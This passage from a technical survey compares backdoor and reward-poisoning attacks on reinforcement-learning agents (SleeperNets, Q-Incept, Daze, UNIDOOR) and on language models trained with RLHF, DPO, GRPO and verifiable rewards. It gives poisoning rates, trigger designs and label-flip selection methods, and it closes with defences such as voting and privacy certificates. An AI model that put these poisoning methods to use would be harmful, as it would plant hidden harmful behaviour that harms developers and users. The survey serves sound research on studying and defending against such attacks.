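| Left (target) | 1 | 1 + 81 = 82 | 1 − 81 = −80 | −80 + 81 = 1 |
| Right | −1 | −1 + 90 = 89 | 0 − 90 = −90 | −90 + 90 = 0 |

With fixed rewards, the robot still does better by going right. Larger fixed rewards would solve the problem here, but if the trigger brings a bonus, the victim gains by prolonging the episode to meet more triggers, much as the greedy attack's bonus can keep a MountainCar victim away from the flag. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that in some tasks no fixed reward, whatever its size, achieves both of the attack's aims.

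SleeperNets subtracts the discounted value of whatever comes next, so only the match with the target action counts:

altered reward = (1 for the target action, otherwise 0) − γV(s′)

It also corrects the reward on the step before the trigger, so that encountering a trigger doesn't change the agent's expected return. Rathbun and colleagues proved that a policy is then optimal in the poisoned environment only if it takes the target action in every triggered state and behaves optimally in all other states. The attacker estimates V(s′) from the rest of the recorded episode, so it has to alter the data after the episode ends.

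SleeperNets reached a 100% attack success rate on six tasks, including driving and stock trading, while the attacked agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. A version of TrojDRL that altered only observations and rewards reached at least 98% on two Atari games but only 57% on Highway Merge, a driving task, which suggests that Atari games are an easy test for backdoors.

The adjusted rewards can fall far outside the task's natural range. In the corridor they are −80 and −90, although no genuine reward is below 0, and a victim that clips rewards would erase most of the difference between them. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) therefore requires altered rewards to stay within the natural range. Suppose that range is 0 to 1, the target action ends the episode, and the alternative earns 1 on every later step. With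 γ = 0.9 the alternative is worth 9, but the target action's reward can be at most 1. Forcing the victim to try the target action more often doesn't help, because it doesn't change what the action earns.

Q-Incept changes the record of what the victim did. It finds stored steps on which the victim's action led to a high return, inserts the trigger and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In the corridor example, the robot docks, but its memory then shows that it saw the trigger, waited and earned the docking reward. To find high-return actions, the attacker learns Q-values and looks for the action with the highest one. Q-Incept reached 100% attack success on several tasks while keeping rewards within their natural range.

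### What happened on continuous tasks

In their 2026 study of untrusted simulators, Rathbun and colleagues adapted two of these attacks to continuous actions. They graded the altered reward by the largest error in any coordinate and named the results TrojDRL-C and SleeperNets-C. (The printed formula lacks a minus sign and would reward errors. SleeperNets-C scored almost 100% on one task, which suggests that the experiments used the right sign.)

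Rathbun and colleagues left out Q-Incept because it has to find the action with the highest Q-value, which is hard when actions are continuous. An attacker might train an actor network to find that action, as DDPG does, but the researchers say this extension needs separate research.

They attacked PPO victims on three standard robot tasks, including a two-jointed arm called Reacher, and on two tasks they built themselves. In Intersection, a wheeled robot must let another robot pass before crossing, and the target action is to accelerate. In Waiter, a robot carries a ball on a plate, and the target action is to accelerate while turning. The trigger appeared on 1% of training steps, and the tolerance was 0.2 for each number in the action. Each table cell gives the success rate, then the benign return. Daze is their own attack.

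| Task (numbers per action) | Return without attack | TrojDRL-C | SleeperNets-C | Daze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (6) | 1,736 | 20.3%; 604 | 3.3%; 1,511 | 92.4%; 1,628 |
| Hopper (3) | 2,085 | 25.6%; 985 | 7.5%; 1,932 | 94.1%; 2,322 |
| Reacher (2) | −5.4 | 65.5%; −15.8 | 0.0%; −5.3 | 98.5%; −5.1 |
| Intersection (2) | 238 | 65.5%; 224 | 99.8%; 159 | 92.3%; 227 |
| Waiter (2) | 441 | 5.4%; 375 | 74.5%; 404 | 93.2%; 393 |

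The two adapted attacks failed in different ways. On the three standard tasks, TrojDRL-C damaged the victim's normal performance without reliably producing the target action. SleeperNets-C left normal performance almost intact, but the trigger usually failed to produce the target action. Its 74.5% success rate on Waiter has a standard deviation of 49 points, which is about the largest possible for percentages with that average, so the attack must have worked almost perfectly in some runs and failed in others.

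On Atari games, where the trigger appeared on 0.3% of steps, all the attacks did well.

| Game | Return without attack | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept | Daze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 17,322 | 88.2%; 17,113 | 100%; 17,194 | 100%; 17,749 | 99.3%; 18,052 |
| Frogger | 380 | 95.7%; 373 | 100%; 477 | 99.2%; 438 | 99.9%; 480 |
| Pacman | 629 | 98.6%; 428 | 100%; 525 | 100%; 457 | 99.4%; 592 |
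| Breakout | 477 | 98.5%; 495 | 100%; 490 | 100%; 456 | 97.6%; 466 |

One likely reason for the contrast is how often a victim chooses the target action by chance. The robot tasks ran for 2 million steps, about 20,000 of them triggered. Over those triggered steps, a victim acting at random would be expected to hit the target 0.02 times in HalfCheetah, 20 times in Hopper, and about 200 times in a task with two numbers per action. Breakout ran for 15 million steps, 45,000 of them triggered, and random play would be expected to hit the target 2,500 times even with the full list of 18 Atari actions.

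A graded reward should make the attack less dependent on the victim taking the target action by chance, and it did in Xu and Singh's attack on Hopper. But their attacker altered the reward on practically every step, not one in a hundred. TrojDRL-C also forces the victim to take the target action on some triggered steps, which may be why it beat SleeperNets-C on the three standard tasks. The number of action coordinates can't fully explain the results, because Intersection and Reacher both have two, yet SleeperNets-C scored 99.8% on Intersection and 0% on Reacher.

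Part of the drop from Atari to robots could also come from harder tasks rather than the change in action space. TrojDRL's weak result on Highway Merge shows that fixed rewards can fail with discrete actions too.

### How Daze works without touching rewards

Many simulators only receive actions and return states, while the victim's code computes the reward. A malicious simulator developer therefore can't alter rewards, and may not see them. Rathbun and colleagues designed Daze for this attacker. The attack relies on random actions being a bad strategy in almost every task worth training for.

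If the victim doesn't take the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator executes random actions for a while, whatever the victim chooses. If the victim does take it, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the victim choose again from the same state instead of executing the target action, so taking it carries no penalty.

In the earlier one-step task, A earns 1.0, B earns 0.6 and C earns 0.2. If Daze targets C and the trigger appears, choosing C lets the victim choose again and earn 1.0, while choosing A or B leads to a random action worth 0.6 on average. The victim therefore learns to choose C, the worst action, when it sees the trigger. Liu and Lai's attack can't teach this because the victim experiences C's true reward during training. Under Daze, the victim doesn't experience that reward for choosing C in response to the trigger until someone shows it the trigger in the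 real world.

Rathbun and colleagues proved two results, assuming that random actions are never part of an optimal policy. Any policy that is optimal in the poisoned environment takes the target action in every triggered state, and it is also optimal for the original task when no trigger is present. Neither proof depends on listing the actions. With continuous actions, sums over actions become integrals, and "takes the target action" becomes "takes an action within a set tolerance of the target action". The guarantee is weaker for continuous actions because any error within the tolerance counts as zero.

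The guarantee doesn't explain why Daze beat SleeperNets-C, because the same substitution appears to work in the SleeperNets proof. Both proofs describe the best policy in the poisoned environment, but they don't show whether PPO will find it in 2 million steps. That depends on how noticeable the punishment is during training. Daze punishes the victim with a period of random control, which lasts longer the further the victim's action is from the target. On Hopper with a 1% trigger rate, attack success rose from 40% to 92% when the maximum period increased from 2 steps to 16.

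The victim's learning algorithm also matters. Against TD3, Daze succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on all three standard robot tasks. Against DQN, with the trigger on 0.3% of steps, it succeeded 96.5% of the time on Qbert but only 74.1% on Breakout. Raising that share to 1% increased success on Breakout to 90.1%. With these learners, Daze did better on continuous actions than on discrete ones. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that TD3 learns quickly because it estimates the value of the next state, so it can link a disobedient action directly to the bad state that follows.

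Daze interferes with more steps than the trigger rate implies. Victims spent another 2.0% of training under random control in HalfCheetah and 0.3% in Hopper, compared with 0.12% to 0.23% in the Atari games. Rathbun and colleagues report that raising the trigger rate didn't help the other attacks and often lowered the benign return.

They also transferred the Intersection and Waiter policies to physical robots. When they hung a foam plus sign in view, one robot drove into the other and the waiter robot spun into a wall. These were demonstrations without a reported success rate.

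### Two attacks that report success in both spaces

UNIDOOR adjusts the size of its altered rewards during training. The attacker raises them if the victim is ignoring the trigger and lowers them if the victim's normal performance is suffering. Oubo Ma and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks and counted a continuous action as a hit if its Euclidean distance from the target action was at most 0.05.

Against PPO victims with a single backdoor, UNIDOOR's success rate averaged 88% over four discrete tasks and 90% over five continuous ones. Continuous actions needed extra help because the victim would seldom produce an action close to the target by itself, so UNIDOOR sometimes replaces the recorded action with such an action. Without these replacements, success fell from 89% to 42% on the robot tasks, but only from 86% to 84% on six classic tasks, four of them discrete.

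Ma and colleagues also tested TrojDRL's fixed rewards of +1 and −1 on the robot tasks, and got very different results from those of TrojDRL-C.

| Task | TrojDRL-C, every torque within 0.2 | TrojDRL rewards, Euclidean distance within 0.05 | UNIDOOR, Euclidean distance within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20.3% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| Hopper | 25.6% | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Reacher | 65.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% |

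The two studies agree more closely on the damage to normal performance. TrojDRL-C left victims with 35% of the normal return on HalfCheetah and 47% on Hopper. On Ma and colleagues' scale, where 0 is roughly a random policy and 1 a fully trained one, victims scored 0.66 and 0.44 with TrojDRL's rewards, and 0.84 and 0.82 with UNIDOOR.

In the supply-chain attack in *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker supplies an opponent for the victim to train against. The opponent makes only legal moves, and the attacker doesn't alter the rewards or tamper with the simulator. The opponent gives the trigger by standing still for four steps. If the victim then performs the chosen sequence of actions, the opponent starts losing on purpose, which raises the victim's genuine rewards.

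With the trigger starting on 3% of occasions, the attack succeeded 31% to 67% of the time across three two-player Atari games when victims saw only the last ten frames. It succeeded 39% to 91% of the time when victims' networks had a longer memory, probably because the reward for obeying comes later. In the one test with continuous actions, a game called Simple Push, a victim without the longer memory produced the sequence 78% of the time, higher than any comparable Atari result.

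The attack was only partly successful, because the victim's return without the trigger fell from −24.4 to −42.7. At a trigger rate of 5%, the attack's success rate rose to 83%, but the return without the trigger fell to −47.8. The victim had adapted to an opponent that sometimes lost deliberately, so its average return during training (−32.6 at the 3% rate) was higher than its return against a normal opponent.

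### Does the definition of success explain the difference?

TrojDRL's rewards did much better in Ma and colleagues' experiments even though their test was stricter. Any action within a Euclidean distance of 0.05 is also within 0.2 in every torque, so a victim that scored 99.5% on their test would score at least that on the looser one. The difference must therefore come from the attacks or the experiments.

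Several differences between the studies could explain why TrojDRL-C failed. It used a graded reward, while Ma and colleagues gave +1 inside the tolerance and −1 outside it. A victim is unlikely to find a sudden step in reward by chance, as Xu and Singh's neighbourhood attack showed, but an attacker can remove that difficulty by planting examples of the target action in the victim's data. A step may then give the victim a clearer signal than a graded reward. The studies also used different physics simulators and triggers, and possibly altered different shares of the training steps. Nobody has compared the two reward rules with everything else held fixed. The failure of this one adaptation therefore does not show that agents with continuous actions resist TrojDRL.

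In Daze and UNIDOOR, as in Luo and colleagues' attack, the tolerance is part of the attack. It determines which actions avoid punishment or earn the bonus, so widening it changes what the victim learns as well as how the researchers score its actions. Ma and colleagues found that a slightly wider tolerance didn't improve UNIDOOR's results, and suggest that it makes the link between the trigger and the target action less clear.

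A tolerance is reasonable for an attacker if every action within it has the same effect. For example, a robot that accelerates into an intersection at 90% of full power crashes just as surely as one at 100%. But most of the continuous targets in these studies are at an end of the range, such as full torque or no movement on a scale from 0 to 1. These targets may be unusually easy to hit, because software often replaces an output beyond the limit with the limit itself, so a victim that overshoots the target still hits it exactly.

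The Simple Push result is hard to explain unless the victim's outputs were already piling up at zero, as they would if the software turned negative outputs into zeros. The opponent starts losing only after it sees the whole sequence, so the victim has to produce it unprompted at least occasionally. If the victim chose each of the sequence's 20 numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability of getting them all within 0.01 of zero would be 10⁻⁴⁰. A target torque in the middle of the range would be a harder test of whether these attacks can control a continuous action precisely, because outputs wouldn't pile up there in the same way.

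## Does this apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a finite vocabulary, so its action space is discrete. Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in language models by corrupting the data used to determine their rewards. But these attacks differ from those on control agents, and most findings about action distance and target expertise have not been tested on language models.

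### What differs from a control task

The Llama 2 models in several of these experiments have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, compared with at most 18 actions in an Atari game. The reward usually comes once, for the whole response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. PPO then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

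Training starts from a pretrained policy, and usually penalizes the model for drifting away from it. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write the objective as maximizing

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference policy that training started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, the best policy gives every response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

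The drift penalty means that an attacker must raise the reward more to teach a less likely response. Suppose all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, and the attacker wants one with reference probability p to appear half the time. The attacker must raise that response's reward by β log((1 − p)/p). With β = 0.1, the increase is 0.69 if p is one in a thousand and 1.38 if p is one in a million. No finite increase would make the model give that response every time.

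Some developers remove this penalty. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) cites several papers that propose removing it, and omits the penalty from its own experiments.

### Is the action a token or a whole response?

A language model's action can be defined as either a single token or the whole response. If the action is a token, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. If the action is the whole response, the task lasts one step, which simplifies the mathematics. But there are then about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible actions for a response of 100 tokens, so the model can learn about most responses only from similar ones it has tried.

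In practice, many training methods reward the response and update the tokens. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and calculates for each

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose six of 12 answers to a maths problem are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of +1. If three of the correct answers also contain an irrelevant phrase, GRPO reinforces the phrase too.

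Blagoev and colleagues used this to attack a decentralised system, in which several computers train copies of a model and share their responses. The malicious participants added unwanted content to correct answers, so every reward was genuine. When they supplied 25% of the responses, the honest participants' models included a chosen phrase nearly 100% of the time within 40 rounds of training. About 90% of the relevant answers contained the false sum 2 + 2 = 5, and just over half of the programs loaded the attacker's chosen code library. The main experiments used small models with 1.5 billion parameters.

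### How far apart are two responses?

The 0/1 distance treats a paraphrase as no closer than an unrelated sentence. Counting the positions where the tokens differ is little better, because one extra word at the start shifts everything after it. Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, fixes that problem but ignores meaning, so "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" are only one insertion apart.

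*RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack that flips labels to make models write longer responses. The attack scores both responses in each pair with a clean reward model and leaves out pairs whose scores are far apart, so that the flipped labels do less damage to the general accuracy of the reward model trained on them. However, two responses with the same score can differ in every other way.

Another option is to compare whole policies. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) uses the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities that two policies give each response, and averages the total over prompts. This distance runs from 0 to 2. If both policies are deterministic, half of it equals the 0/1 mismatch, so it also counts paraphrases as errors.

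Most experiments instead report the share of responses that show unwanted behaviour, as judged by a person or another model. This works like the tolerance radius for continuous actions, since any response that shows the behaviour counts as a hit. A high success rate therefore shows that the model learned a kind of behaviour, but not that it learned a particular target policy. If the attacker wants responses with a certain meaning, a distance based on embeddings or a judge's rating would make more sense than one based on tokens.

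### Poisoned preferences

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator. In some of the roughly 42,500 comparisons, they added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful response was marked as preferred.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) lowered its accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 42.5%, without lowering its accuracy on normal prompts. But getting the backdoor into the language model itself required poisoning 5%, for models with both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, though 3% was enough if PPO went through the prompts twice or if the attacker poisoned only one topic. One obstacle is that the attacker can't write the responses during PPO, so the model has to produce harmful ones itself before the reward model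 can reinforce them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons. It treats β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) as the reward for a response, and raises this quantity for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on DPO needed 4% to 5% poisoned data when they randomly chose which comparisons to poison, about the same as attacks on PPO.

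They then trained a clean model and poisoned the comparisons where it most strongly favoured the preferred response. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned this way, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting Llama 2 model at 3.42 out of 5, compared with 3.43 when 4% were poisoned at random. The attacker needs knowledge of the victim model, because the most useful comparisons to poison differ between models. Selection of this kind had made little difference to Rando and Tramèr's attack. Attacks without a trigger were much harder and required poisoning about 25% of the data, even with careful selection.

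Sanderson and colleagues compared the two routes on the same preference dataset. They also poisoned the earlier supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies example responses.

| Study | Training method | Poisoned preference data | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | reward model and PPO | 5%, random | backdoor works |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | 4–5%, random | backdoor works |
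| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | 0.5%, selected | about as harmful as 4% random |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | 1.5%, random | 92.8% success |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | 2%, random | 100% success |
| Sanderson and colleagues | reward model and PPO | 5%, random | near 0% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | reward model and PPO, fine-tuning also poisoned | 5%, random | works, except on the smallest model |

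The evidence suggests that learning directly from preferences is easier to attack, but the amount of poisoned data needed varies too much between studies to give a reliable threshold. Rando and Tramèr's successful attack on PPO with 5% poisoned data seems to conflict with Sanderson and colleagues' near-zero result. This may be because Rando and Tramèr also used poisoned data for fine-tuning, although they state that their attack works without it.

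When only the fine-tuning data was poisoned, clean DPO or PPO afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to near zero, but poisoning the preferences as well restored the backdoor. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the preferences gave 100% success. Sanderson and colleagues present this as a better way to poison 1.5% of the data, but the two percentages refer to different datasets. The 0.5% is of only 4,500 examples of refusals, so the combined attack needed about 450 poisoned examples, compared with about 640 for poisoning 1.5% of the preferences alone.

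### Which labels should an attacker flip?

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai calculate which labels an attacker should flip to install a target policy. They study a simplified DPO learner in which each response has a fixed list of features ψ and a probability proportional to exp(ψ · θ), where θ is the learned weights. The attacker knows the features and can flip existing labels, but can't add comparisons.

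Each comparison pushes the weights towards the preferred response, and pushes less if the model already agrees. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 80%, the push has a strength of 0.2. After a flip, the comparison pushes the other way with a strength of 0.8. The total change is 1, and it would still be 1 if the model had been 60% or 99% sure. Each flip therefore changes the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector:

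v = β × (features of the preferred response − features of the rejected response)

Training ends where the gradient is zero. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy's weights. To make training end there, the attacker needs a set of flips whose gradient changes add up to −g†. Finding the smallest such set is hard in general because the number of possible sets doubles with every comparison. Yang and colleagues give two methods. One converts the task into a search for a nearby point on a lattice (a regular grid in many dimensions), which is practical only for small datasets. The other repeatedly picks the flip whose gradient change best aligns with what is still needed to reach −g†.

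They also prove when an attack must fail. The features have length at most 1, so no flip changes the gradient by more than 2β, and the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. A second test takes into account how similar the flips are. No set of K flips can reach the target exactly if

‖g†‖² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

where B is the length of the longest vector v, and μ is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two of them. With B = 1 and five flips, the attack is impossible if ‖g†‖ exceeds 3 when μ is 0.2, but only if it exceeds 5 when μ is 1. Varied comparisons are harder to exploit because their effects don't add up in one direction.

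The first bound implies that a smaller β requires more flips, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller β makes poisoning easier. The bound treats g† as fixed, but g† changes with β. A smaller β also weakens the penalty on drift, so the same labels can move the policy further.

In a test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods found the seven flips that produced the target policy. Retraining on the flipped labels moved the policy an ℓ1 distance of 0.224 from the clean one, which means about 11% of the probability shifted to other responses. Across the tests on this dataset, the attacked policies ended up about 0.012 from their targets. But Yang and colleagues had created each target by flipping labels, so they knew it was reachable. Seven flips are also 14% of the labels, and the learner is far simpler than a full language model.

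For attacks through the reward model, *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how to replace a poisoned dataset with one that produces the same reward function with fewer flipped labels.

### Automatically checked rewards

Developers increasingly train models on maths and programming problems, where software can check the answer. This training uses no preference labels that an attacker could flip, which is why Sanderson and colleagues call GRPO robust to preference poisoning. An attacker can still tamper with the training prompts.

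Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added about 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems. Without changing the checker that assigns rewards, they designed the prompts so that harmful responses were more likely than refusals to earn a reward. They tested five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on maths, science and programming. With the trigger present, the attacked models gave harmful responses 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean data. Their accuracy on the original tasks hardly changed. The trigger is a long set of instructions, which makes it easier to spot than a single-word trigger would be.

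Success depended on the number of poisoned prompts, not their share of the training set. For preference poisoning, by contrast, Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share matters more. Similarly, in Nika and colleagues' bounds, the number of added comparisons grows with the size of the clean dataset. A likely reason for the difference is that clean preference data trains the model to refuse harmful requests, while clean maths problems don't train it on such requests at all.

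Research on accidental errors in the answer key has had mixed results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models still improved at maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while other combinations of model and subject got worse at 50%. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some labels earlier work had treated as wrong were correct. Models trained on truly wrong labels did 8% to 10% worse at maths than models trained on clean data. Neither study involved an attacker, and a model that tolerates random errors may still be vulnerable to errors an attacker chooses, as Guo and colleagues' 200 prompts show.

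### Which findings from control tasks carry over?

| Finding from control tasks | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| An attacker can plant a backdoor without spoiling normal performance | Confirmed with poisoned preferences and with automatically checked rewards |
| Some target policies are out of reach | Proved for simplified DPO with a limited number of flips. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried their test only on synthetic problems and control tasks |
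| The attacker intervenes less as the victim learns | Doesn't apply to a fixed preference dataset, and untested for rewards altered during training |
| A penalty that grows with action distance can install a target policy, as in the adaptive target attack | Untested |
| Random targets are easier to install than expert ones | Untested |

The last finding may well reverse for language models. Suppose a random target prescribes a fixed string of 20 random tokens for each prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the reference model typically gives such a string a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ or less. At 10⁻⁹⁰ and with β = 0.1, the attacker would have to raise the string's reward by about 20.7 to make it appear half the time. A fluent 20-token response, in which each token has a probability of 0.3, would need an increase of only 2.4. The model would also never write the random string by chance, so PPO would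 have nothing to reinforce. A control agent usually starts untrained, so it has no comparable preference for skilled behaviour.

The theory also suggests that nearby targets are easier to reach. Without clean data, the number of comparisons that Nika and colleagues' attacker needs against DPO grows roughly with the square of the distance between the target's weights and the reference policy's. They also conclude that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as this distance grows. Yang and colleagues note that targets closer to the policy learned from clean data are generally easier to reach because g† is smaller, though the available flips must still point in the right direction.

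However, a bad answer can be closer to the starting policy than an expert one. A fluent but false answer can be close to what the model already writes, while a correct proof of a hard theorem can be very far from it. An attacker might therefore find the false answer easier to teach than the proof, even if random text is the hardest target of all.

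## Which defences work, and do discrete actions help them?

An agent's owner can defend it by assuming that the rewards may be poisoned, limiting how much any part of the data can influence the policy, or checking the trained agent for a backdoor. A finite action list makes some of these defences easier, because the owner can train several policies and count how many choose each action, but it doesn't make rewards harder to poison.

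### Planning for the worst true reward

An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible leaves a pattern that the learner can use. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers an attacker who makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by Euclidean distance, that lets the target policy outscore every other policy by a set margin. The learner works out which true rewards could have led to the rewards it sees, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score across them.

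In the one-step task, action A earns 1.0, B earns 0.6 and C earns 0.2. The smallest change to the rewards that makes C the best action by 0.3 is as follows.

| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward | Share of choices under the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| C (target) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/3 |

The learner sees only the poisoned rewards. If it knows the margin, it can infer that if the attacker lowered A's reward by x and B's by y, the attacker must have raised C's by x + y. Always choosing C could therefore earn arbitrarily little. Choosing each action a third of the time earns 0.6 whatever x and y are, and no other mixture has a better worst case. An undefended learner would choose C and earn 0.2. The defence can't recover the full 1.0, because A and B look identical in the poisoned data.

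In tasks with many states, the defence guarantees that the defence policy's true score is at least its score under the poisoned rewards. On a four-state chain, the attacker's target policy had a true score of −0.42, the defence policy 0.03 and the optimal policy 0.34. Despite the guarantee, Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defence policy can do worse than the target policy in some environments.

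The guarantee also depends on the attacker making the smallest possible change. If the attacker only raised C's reward, from 0.2 to 1.3, the learner would split its choices between A and C, expecting 1.15 on average but earning 0.6. The adaptive target attack doesn't make the smallest change either, since it subtracts the same Δ from the reward of every wrong discrete action. Because it never raises a reward, every policy's true score is at least its poisoned score, with or without the defence, so the guarantee adds nothing.

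An attacker can also defeat the defence by changing the rewards enough to create a larger margin than the learner assumes. In the example, if the learner assumes a margin of at most 0.2 and C leads by 0.3, it treats the rewards as genuine and chooses C. Assuming a very large margin is risky too, because the learner may then abandon the best policy even when there has been no attack.

The method requires finite sets of states and actions because it compares the target policy with every policy that differs from it in one state. With continuous actions, there are infinitely many such policies.

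### Clipping and filtering rewards

A defence that needs less computation is to clip rewards to a plausible range and discard outliers. Tashman and Cherkaoui (*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, 2026) used both on a continuous-action SAC agent that controls a radio transmitter and a signal-reflecting surface. They report that the defence maintained the network's performance under reward poisoning. Neither step depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous.

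A filter can fail early in training if it learns what is normal from poisoned rewards. In MountainCar with Δ = 3 and the target action "coast", a victim that still acts at random gets −4 on two-thirds of steps and −1 on the rest. The mean is −3 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so the genuine reward of −1 is further from the mean than the poisoned one. Once the victim takes an action other than coasting on only 5% of steps, −4 is more than four standard deviations below the mean and easy to spot, but by then the victim has learned the target policy. A filter set up on clean rewards wouldn't have this problem.

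### Certification by voting

Some defences come with a certificate, which is a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a particular result. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It divides the recorded episodes into separate parts, trains one policy on each and lets the policies vote on every action. An episode's content alone determines which part it goes into, so adding or removing one episode affects only one policy. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, because the new one may go into a different part.

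Suppose nine policies vote on what the corridor robot should do.

| Action | Clean votes | Two policies corrupted | Three policies corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Left | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each corrupted policy can switch its vote from "right" to "left", which reduces the lead by two. The choice is therefore safe against K corrupted policies if the lead is greater than 2K. Here the lead is six, so two corrupted policies can't change the action, but three can produce a tie.

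Now suppose the nine policies choose a torque, and their outputs are −0.8, 0.26, 0.27, 0.28, 0.29, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34. Eight of them nearly agree, but each value gets only one vote, so there is no lead to certify. Rounding to Tang and Agrawal's 11 bins doesn't help here, because the bins for 0.2 and 0.4 meet at 0.3 and the eight votes split four to four.

The owner could use the median instead, which is 0.29. If an attacker corrupts any two policies, the median stays between 0.27 and 0.32, so the attacker can still change the torque, but only within that range. With six torques, taking the median of each one separately could also produce a combination that none of the policies chose.

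Wu and colleagues also tried adding up votes over several recent steps. This made actions harder to change in the Atari game Freeway, where the right action often stays the same from one step to the next. It often did worse than single-step voting in Breakout and a driving task.

Certifying individual actions doesn't directly certify the total reward, because one changed action can lead the agent into states it would not otherwise have visited. Wu and colleagues therefore search through every sequence of actions that an attack of a given size could cause. The search requires a finite set of actions and a deterministic environment, and it grows exponentially with episode length.

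The certificate also requires most of the episodes to be clean. An attacker can easily exceed the limit by spreading small changes across the dataset. If an attacker altered the rewards at 2% of the steps in a recorded dataset, choosing the steps independently, about 87% of 100-step episodes would contain at least one altered reward.

### A certificate for both kinds of action

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate datasets with differential privacy, a technique normally used to stop a model from revealing individual records. During training, the algorithm caps each record's influence on an update and adds random noise. A record can be a single step or a whole episode.

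As a result, altering a given number of records can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most some factor f, apart from a small allowance q. If the total reward lies between 0 and b, this gives

expected score after poisoning ≥ (clean score − bq) / f

For example, if the clean score is 100, f is 1.6 and q is negligible, the score can't fall below 62.5. Altering more records increases f, and adding more noise reduces it. The formula involves only the total reward, so it applies equally to discrete actions such as joystick buttons and continuous ones such as torques, even in random environments.

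Liu and colleagues also certify individual actions, but only discrete ones. They train 50 policies and count how many choose each action. Suppose 90% choose right and 5% choose left, and q is negligible. Poisoning can lower right's share to 90/f% and raise left's to 5f%, so right stays ahead as long as f² is below 18. With continuous actions, the privacy guarantee could instead limit the probability that a torque falls within a dangerous range, though they don't develop this.

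The table compares the paper's method with COPA at the noise level chosen to make the two methods' rewards similar. C51 is a variant of DQN that predicts the distribution of future rewards instead of only their average. The last two columns show how many altered episodes each method tolerates before an action can change, averaged over steps.

| Task and learner | Reward without noise | Reward with noise | COPA's reward | Episodes tolerated with noise | Episodes tolerated by COPA |
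|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 | 58.7 | 10.1 |
| Freeway, C51 | 21.3 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 37.8 | 9.7 |
| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 320.8 | 325.7 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 270.4 | 330.1 | 9.3 | 6.3 |

The advantage is large in Freeway but small in Breakout, where the C51 agent also loses much more reward than under COPA. On HalfCheetah, which has continuous actions, only the bound on total reward is available, and noise reduced the average reward from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5.

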